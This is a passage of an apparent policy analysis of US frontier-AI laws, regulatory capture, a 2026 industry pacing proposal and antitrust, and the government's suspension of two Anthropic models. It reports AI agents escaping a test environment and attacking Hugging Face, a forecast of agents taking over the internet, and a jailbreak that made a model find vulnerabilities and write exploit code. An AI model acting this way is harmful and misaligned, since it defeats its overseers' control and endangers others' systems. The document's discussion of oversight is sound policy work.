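| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California; university research is exempt | As in California, plus a filing every two years and a share of the state's costs | $1 million, then $3 million |
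| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly filing, a share of the state's costs and an independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million |

The New York and Illinois filing requirements are closer to registration than licensing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* bars large frontier developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state from January 2027 without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the provision lists no grounds on which the agency could refuse a complete one. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company the rule covers. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* sets up a similar register.

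Both states charge large developers a "pro rata" share of the cost of running the system, but neither statute sets a formula. Suppose administration costs $5 million a year and five developers qualify. Equal shares would cost each developer $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. Shares proportional to revenue would cost every developer the same percentage, removing the largest developers' advantage. In this example, the fees are too small for either formula to affect which companies stay in business.

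Of the requirements in these laws, the independent audit in Illinois comes closest to the $10 million example. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, starts the yearly audits in January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. Incumbents would therefore have almost 18 months to prepare after the governor's signature in July 2026, while a company that qualifies in 2029 would have three months. That company could anticipate the deadline, because the test uses the previous year's revenue.

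Companies could spend more on audits if Congress acts. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026 that would use the same revenue threshold but require an audit every six months. If each audit cost $10 million, a company just over the threshold would pay 4% of its annual revenue. The draft would also block state laws on AI development for three years, sparing developers the cost of complying with several states' rules.

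Nobody has good figures for what the existing laws cost. Rinehart (2025), in *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, calls such estimates notoriously unreliable, though he thinks AI rules in general could cost businesses billions of dollars. California's law probably adds little cost for the largest developers, since, according to the statute, the major companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Salop and Scheffman described a similar situation, in which a standard costs the leader little because the leader already meets it. California's law differs from their case in that the full standard doesn't apply to a rival until its revenue passes $500 million.

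These laws are likely to affect more companies over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm adds that the laws cover any developer whose models people in the three states can use, wherever the company is based. As more developers cross the compute threshold, small ones will avoid the expensive duties mainly because their revenue is below the revenue threshold. The EU has no revenue threshold, so its rules are more likely to apply to a small developer that trains a large model.

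Fixed maximum fines also favour large companies, though less obviously. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the American threshold of $500 million, but 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. The largest developers therefore have the least financial reason to obey.

### Influence over tests and thresholds

Incumbents might gain more from influencing how regulators apply a law than from the costs it imposes. California's law lets developers decide how they will measure catastrophic risk, but their frameworks must describe how they take account of "industry-consensus best practices". The companies with the largest safety teams will do much to shape that consensus. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* advises frontier developers to work with policymakers on the scope of regulation, and says a company's own risk protocols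 can help shape industry standards. A newcomer with an unusual but equally safe method would then have to explain why it departs from the norm.

Incumbents could also try to influence the thresholds. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. It must consider the views of industry, academics, the open-source community and government bodies. Incumbents could argue for a lower revenue threshold that would cover their rivals, or a higher compute threshold that would exempt some of their own models.

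Large companies may also gain an advantage when complying with one set of rules counts as complying with another. A separate Illinois bill would consider a developer's duty to produce a safety protocol met if the developer accepted the EU's requirements or made an agreement with a federal agency. This would save money for any company that operates in both Illinois and the EU, but large companies are more likely to have already done the work the EU requires and to have the contacts for a federal agreement.

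A draft bill leaked from Anthropic is a more direct case of influence. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe the bill, which the company privately shared with lawmakers in 2026. It would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and would let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. The standard for blocking a dangerous model would be so high that critics doubt anyone would ever use the power. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the draft. Illinois also lets developers pay their auditors, but the text of its bill bars either side from having a financial interest in the other or making payment depend on the result.

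Critics of Anthropic's draft complained that it required too little of AI companies. Critics who expect compliance costs to entrench incumbents make the opposite complaint, that incumbents want strict rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Regulatory capture can produce either kind of rule. A lenient rule costs newcomers little but does little to prevent catastrophe, while a strict one may reduce the number of competitors and still make the remaining ones safer.

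The industry's public record is more consistent with a preference for rules that are cheap to follow than for rules that keep competitors out. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that the governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, because of objections from the technology industry. OpenAI and similar companies also had concerns about SB 53, although it no longer required independent audits. However, Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of the Illinois law, which does require independent audits. Perhaps they had concluded by then that their own audits would be affordable, or that a few states with similar laws were better than many with different ones. They may also sincerely want safer AI, and their endorsement alone doesn't show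 which of these motives they had.

Incumbents may not need new rules to protect their position. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that large technology firms have often turned existing regulations to their advantage rather than seeking new barriers. It also predicts that any central AI regulator would face pressure from lawyers, universities, health-care companies and other established groups whose income AI threatens. A regulator captured by those groups would hold back both leading AI companies and newcomers.

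Even some people who are usually wary of regulation accept light rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. Accusations of regulatory capture have been louder when companies propose to limit development together, as some did in September 2026.

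### Evidence from a privacy law

No published study appears to have measured whether an AI law has entrenched the leading developers. It is too early for one, because California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's audits have not begun. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge even whether the law worked.

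The best measurements concern a different law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators began to enforce in May 2018. It restricts how organisations use personal data and applies to small companies as well as large ones. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied its effect on the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. They checked more than 27,000 popular websites before and after enforcement began and recorded which of these vendors appeared on each.

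Within a week, websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for users in the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. Market concentration, usually measured by adding up the squares of companies' market shares, rose by 17%. The increase came mostly from vendors that handle personal data, and companies owned by Google and Facebook gained the largest relative share.

These results support the idea that regulation can favour incumbents, and they suggest that one reason is customers' caution, which cost calculations miss. A website that uses a vendor can itself be punished for breaking the privacy law, so it has a reason to choose a vendor that looks safe. A hospital or bank buying AI might likewise prefer a developer whose safety framework regulators already know, even if a start-up's framework were just as good.

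However, the overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, a short time for an effect that is supposed to last. They persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. Websites may have cut back briefly out of caution, then relaxed when few fines followed. The study also measured how many sites used each vendor, not the vendors' revenue or power over prices.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, they estimated that the law would reduce both app use and the benefit to users by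 about a third in the long run, before counting any gain in privacy.

The fall in new apps is the more worrying result for AI, because the harm is hard to see when a company never starts. But an app store is a poor model of frontier AI development. One person can write an app in a few weeks, so even a modest legal cost may stop the project, whereas a frontier developer already needs hundreds of millions of dollars. The study also relies heavily on comparing the periods before and after the law, and Google's own changes to its store could account for part of the difference. The number of apps is a weak measure of concentration, since many of those that left may have had hardly any users.

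The GDPR has no revenue threshold that exempts small app developers from its main duties. The three American AI laws apply only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and they put their expensive duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The privacy studies would apply more closely to an AI law that required the same audit from every developer, but none of the four AI laws does that.

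## Was the 2026 proposal to slow the frontier a safety measure or a cartel?

Existing laws on frontier models let each developer set its own pace. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies proposed slowing down together. Supporters saw the proposal as a safety measure, while critics saw it as a cartel, in which competitors agree to compete less so that each can earn more.

People in the industry had been discussing the idea since the summer. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body. That month, employees of frontier companies also published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development, because competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory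 added that implementing this badly could make things worse. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay that set off the dispute.

### The three steps in Amodei's essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is an incident in July, when about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.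 Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he does not explain the basis for this forecast. That is a fair criticism of the timetable, but the July attack did happen, and both OpenAI and Hugging Face have published accounts of it.

Amodei's plan has three steps, and each would bind a different group:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside testers continuing access, like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies.
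- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

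NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes one version of pacing that Amodei favours, a system of checkpoints. When a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would have to show that it had certain safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. Amodei does not use "pacing" to mean that companies stop training models. He thinks an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

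He also writes that coordinated pacing would give developers this time without sacrificing commercial advantage. A company that wanted a safer industry would have to offer its rivals some such assurance, but so would one that wanted a cartel.

In his essay, Amodei wants the government to "issue a narrow waiver" of antitrust law for certain kinds of safety conversations (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*). *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) says the waiver would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Amodei's first choice, however, is regulation that covers every American frontier company, because it would also reach those unwilling to cooperate.

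Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same day to match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Hassabis backed a version of the plan. Governments were much less supportive. President Trump called fear of AI a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

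### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year developing better models. If one cuts its spending by $3 billion and the other doesn't, the first loses $5 billion in sales to its rival and ends up $2 billion worse off. If both cut by $3 billion, neither loses sales to the other and each is $3 billion better off, but their customers wait longer for better AI. The companies might use the extra time to make their models safer, or they might keep the money.

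Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without weighing their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it. Holland & Knight warn that an agreement on pacing could look like competitors restricting output or slowing innovation. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had already raised the problem in June, after Anthropic mentioned the possibility of a coordinated pause.

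A safety motive might not help the companies much in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court held that the rule of reason does not allow the argument that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

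A company that slows down by itself makes no agreement, so Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not prohibit it. Companies can also lobby together for a limit set by Congress, and they can obey one. Rivals take a legal risk when they agree on a limit among themselves, and merely having an official host their meeting does not remove that risk.

Congress and the antitrust agencies could reduce the danger in several ways. An article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Anthropic had asked for such guidance, so the company's interest predates the September essay. Guidance would make a government lawsuit less likely, but customers and competitors could still sue. Existing law protects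 some joint research, but Holland & Knight call that protection partial, and it fits poorly with a promise to do less research. A waiver from Congress could also block private lawsuits, but it would not cover European competition law, and Constantin notes that there is nobody in Europe to ask for an equivalent.

Whether the proposal was a safety measure or a cartel depends largely on what an antitrust waiver would allow companies to discuss. Customers lose very little if companies share ways of catching a model that deceives its testers, but an agreement on how soon each company may improve its model restricts something customers pay for. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest AI companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley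 and Rao, 2026) calls the request for a waiver a ruse.

### "Go ahead"

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, had accused Amodei in August of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. He answered the essay on 13 September in a post that Townhall (2026) reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, and that if their unreleased models frighten them, they can slow down without anyone's permission. He said they don't need to suspend antitrust law or have their favoured evaluators police weaker competitors. Slowing down, he argued, would earn them goodwill for the next discussion of regulation, but refusing to do so until they got the rules they wanted would show they were after regulatory capture.

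Sacks is right that each company could slow down alone, and Amodei had already committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone. But Sacks also suggested that the easiest way for the two companies to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Antitrust lawyers worry about agreements between two companies that dominate a market, so if the two have a duopoly, as he claims, such an agreement carries more legal risk.

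Supporters of coordination reply that neither company wants to be the first to slow down. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that a company that holds back for even a week gives its rivals a chance to take its customers, investors and researchers. She also notes that OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 so it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. But OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security, so competition does not rule out every unilateral delay.

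Sacks also sees selfish reasons for companies to be cautious. A company whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous product-liability claims, and customers prefer predictable models. If he is right, the companies need less help from the government than they say. But liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, so it works poorly against disasters that would cost more than that.

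He also accused the companies of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability. Amodei has since rejected that idea, writing in a follow-up essay of 30 November that AI regulation should not weaken liability, and that a company should still be liable for careless harm even if it has complied with AI legislation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage and agrees with it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei also writes in his essay that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which would have overridden several kinds of state law. Whichever bill Anthropic eventually supports will be better evidence of its position than the essay or the leaked draft.

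Other critics argue that Amodei's plan would protect Anthropic from competition. Il Foglio draws on the theory of raising rivals' costs to argue that a company's self-imposed limit gives it no advantage until the state imposes the same limit on everyone else. The American Conservative predicts that the rules would strangle new companies. It also suggests, without offering evidence, that the real targets may be open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It further argues that a joint slowdown would let companies spend less on training without fear that a rival would overtake them.

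Cutting Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use by one fifth would have saved it about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2026, based on Tom's Hardware's estimate of that spending. If Anthropic moved the same chips to safety research instead, it would save nothing, so its later accounts should help to show whether it cut spending or moved the chips.

Amodei had answered the charge of regulatory capture in August. He told critics that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" (Fortune, 2026). In a post archived by The Code, he wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. He cited California's SB 53, which he said completely exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. He overlooked the law's lighter duties for smaller frontier developers, but the most expensive requirements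 do fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals.

### Who inspects the companies?

Amodei named Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as an example of an evaluator. Sacks called METR's independence a pretence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Townhall's *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI* (2026) lists some of these ties, citing the *New York Post*. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, once worked with Amodei and held an early position on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

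Public records support these claims about Christiano. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Amodei and others. Anthropic named him one of the trust's first members in 2023, and he left in 2024. These ties create a possible conflict of interest, but they don't show that METR has ever softened a finding, and METR denies that they compromise it. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports, though it agreed that the risk was low.

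An evaluator without such ties might still be powerless. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry can police itself. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that those supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale, which went ahead at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

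Funding is another difficulty, because an evaluator that depends on fees from the company it inspects has a reason not to offend it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much access they would have, or whom they would report to.

By then OpenAI had fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding evaluators. Either way, the case shows why evaluators need a clear right to talk to staff, since employees may otherwise keep their worries to themselves for fear of losing their jobs.

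### From the accord to the second essay

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing". The accord encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but it is voluntary. It is therefore open to Karpf's objection, because a company that ignores an evaluator faces no legal penalty.

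The next day Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out what evaluators would need. Apollo, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, warned that embedded evaluation might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies could ignore their findings. It proposed that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators would test and report on publicly. Apollo has an interest in such work because companies hire it to carry out evaluations, but public claims would also make it easier for outsiders to notice a lenient evaluator.

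OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also by Mowshowitz, describes Apollo's terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

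These terms let evaluators make a refusal public. But Mowshowitz points out that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September, because OpenAI provides only selected models and records. He finds that the evaluators at Anthropic haven't received the full promised access either, and suggests that companies want to protect their trade secrets.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) moves from voluntary steps to an outline for legislation. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test the model. According to Hot Air's summary, the government could block its training as well as its release. Embedded evaluators would be compulsory. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that a company would also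 have to wait 60 to 90 days before a new model could help create its successor without human involvement.

Anthropic adopted weaker versions of some of these rules. It delayed starting to train its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and set a trial 14-day wait before using a new model to research the next one. It also says that it moved more than 100 employees from improving capabilities to safety and alignment. By the standard Sacks set, this counts in the company's favour, because it acted before any law bound its competitors. But the figures come from Anthropic, and six weeks is short compared with the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference.

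In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) considers the plan a step in the right direction but far too weak. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, and would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate the agreement.

The antitrust waiver does not appear to have passed by early December. So far, the proposal has produced a voluntary accord, a few contracts with evaluators, and some delays that companies chose themselves.

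### Telling safety from self-interest

Outsiders can check whether a rule binds the companies that proposed it, whether it spares smaller ones, who chooses and pays the evaluators, and whether it affects prices or market entry. A chief executive's motives, which may include both safety and profit, aren't visible to them.

| Text | Does it bind its proposers? | Who chooses the evaluators? | Could it reduce competition? |
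|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September essay | Anthropic accepts evaluators at once; joint limits would bind every frontier company in the democracies | The company | Yes, if rivals agree on a pace |
| White House accord | Only by their own choice | The company | Hardly |
| OpenAI's November agreements | OpenAI only, for a pilot | OpenAI | No |
| Amodei's November essay | Yes, along with other frontier companies | For compulsory tests, the government carries them out or licenses the testers | Yes, if the government blocks a newcomer's training |

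A limit on the pace of development can slow the leader and still protect its lead. Suppose again that the leader's model scores 10, the follower's scores 7, and each improves by one point a month, so the follower is three months behind. If a law slows both to half a point a month, the follower is still three points behind, but that is now six months of progress. If the law slows only the leader, the follower catches up in six months. If the law slows any model that scores 9 or more, the follower reaches 9 after two months, when the leader has reached 11. The follower is then two points behind, which is four months of progress at the slower pace.

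A rule that exempts companies below the frontier can leave a follower more months behind the leader even as it narrows the gap in capability. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI therefore have more reason to worry about a speed limit than a start-up years from the frontier has. The limit would protect Anthropic and OpenAI less if it were stricter for the most capable models. The 60 to 90 day wait may partly have this effect, because it would most slow the companies that have handed the most research to AI, and Anthropic says that Claude already leads 26% of its own development tasks.

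The November essay clearly improves on the accord and the OpenAI agreements, which let companies choose their own evaluators. A government that carries out or licenses the tests could reject an evaluator too close to a company. Who pays the evaluators matters just as much. If Congress collected a fee from the large developers and a public body divided the money among evaluators, no company could punish a critical evaluator by ending its contract.

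The September plan proposes that companies discuss how fast to improve their products, though neither essay proposes that they agree on prices. The charge of forming a cartel is therefore strongest against the waiver. It is weak against embedded evaluators, because a company can admit them without agreeing to anything with its rivals. But evaluators could make an agreement on pace easier to enforce, because a cartel breaks down when its members cheat unnoticed. An honest safety agreement would need the same inspections, since a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions.

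The November plan would reduce the need for rivals to agree on a limit in private, because a regulator would set it. But it would also give that regulator the power to stop a model before training begins. That power is close to a licence, and would favour incumbents in the same way. A short deadline for the regulator and an exemption for developers well below the frontier would reduce that advantage.

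## What happened when the US government restricted one company's models?

Three months before Amodei's September essay, the US Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market without any new law. It used export controls, which normally restrict foreign access to sensitive goods and technology. This was the first known use of such controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It is also the clearest real case of a selective restriction, although it limited who could use the models and still let Anthropic train new ones.

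### From release to shutdown in three days

On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order on voluntary testing, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a system in which the government could examine the most powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The order stated that nothing in that section authorised a mandatory licence.

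A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

The Commerce Department's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

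The directive was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. A 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

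Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had stated in three published opinions since 2009 that export law did not cover remote use of cloud software, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access. The department had also never used the military-intelligence rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

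The letter did not explain the danger in detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. 9to5Mac, citing Axios, reported that an unnamed official had given a similar explanation and that the administration had earlier tried and failed to stop the release.

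Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that runs export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call."

On 26 June the department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard against the Amazon technique. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to future models, provide staff and computing power for testing, and warn the government promptly of serious jailbreaks.

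### How OpenAI fared

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when the government intervened with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), dated 26 June, announced that the company would start with a small group of partners at the government's request, but objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government customers' names and received feedback on them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that two White House offices made the request and that, according to a source, Washington had warned OpenAI not to release the model without approval.

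| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the government used | An order with legal force | A request |
| When it acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who went without the model | All users for 18 days, except that some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after 14 | Everyone outside the approved group, for 13 days |
| What the company changed | A new safeguard and promises of closer cooperation | "Many changes", which it did not describe |

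The government treated OpenAI more mildly, partly because customers did not yet depend on its model. Its request was polite but hard to refuse, because it came two weeks after a competitor had lost its best product. Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order.

Officials described the arrangement inconsistently. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). A week later, when a source told Axios that OpenAI had permission, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

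The difference in treatment also invites suspicion of favouritism. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that in February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. No public evidence connects that dispute to the June order. But the Commerce Department had published no standard for judging models, so it could not easily show that it would have treated another company the same way. In a letter of 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard.

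### Did customers leave?

No published figures appear to show how many customers left Anthropic during the suspension or where they went. The available material is mostly commentary, much of it predicting that Chinese developers would benefit.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, the day after the order and advertised access without borders. A Japanese laboratory promoted its own model as free of the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the timing was no coincidence. That may be true of the advertising, but a competitive model takes much longer than a day to train, so the order gave a selling point to rivals that already existed.

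They also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. The order came only in June, so most of that growth must have other causes. TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026) lists Coinbase and Shopify among the companies that have adopted Chinese models, but says they did so to cut costs.

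A proper measurement would require comparing how much Anthropic's customers used each supplier before, during and after the suspension, and checking whether those who left came back in July. It would also require counting the people who switched from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, and so remained Anthropic customers.

The loss of trust could matter more than the sales lost in June. Foreign governments and companies saw that the US government could cut them off from an American model in one evening, and several European politicians responded by calling for AI under European control, IAPP reports. Such systems take years to build, so any effect would not appear in usage figures for some time.

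The suspension is also a poor test of whether restricting one developer lets a less careful one take the lead. Anthropic could continue its research, though losing access to the two models disrupted the work of its foreign employees, and 18 days is a small part of the time it takes to develop a frontier model. A year-long ban on training would threaten its position much more. The episode does show that a selective rule can affect people it doesn't target, because an order about foreigners cut off Americans too.

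### Did the danger fall?

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. It says several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model that the US government cannot take back from people who have already downloaded it. If these results are right, attackers lost very little capability on 12 June.

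The company ran these tests on its own product and had a strong incentive to play down the problem. Kessler said the government makes independent assessments of frontier models, but S&P Global's account of the hearing includes no results from them. Outsiders therefore have detailed evidence only from the company.

The new safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says it stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. That figure covers one known technique and doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and these then go to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says that government testers examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the testers thought this of the old safeguards, it is harder to see why the flaw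 justified a shutdown.

Security specialists worried about the people who had been using the models for defence. More than 100 specialists signed an open letter against the order, according to AI CERTs' *AI Model Restrictions*, which quotes one specialist, Alex Stamos, as saying that "pulling the best capabilities away from defenders is dangerous". The publisher warns that some of its content may be AI-generated. Nobody seems to have counted the software flaws that went unrepaired because defenders lost access, so the size of this harm is unknown too.

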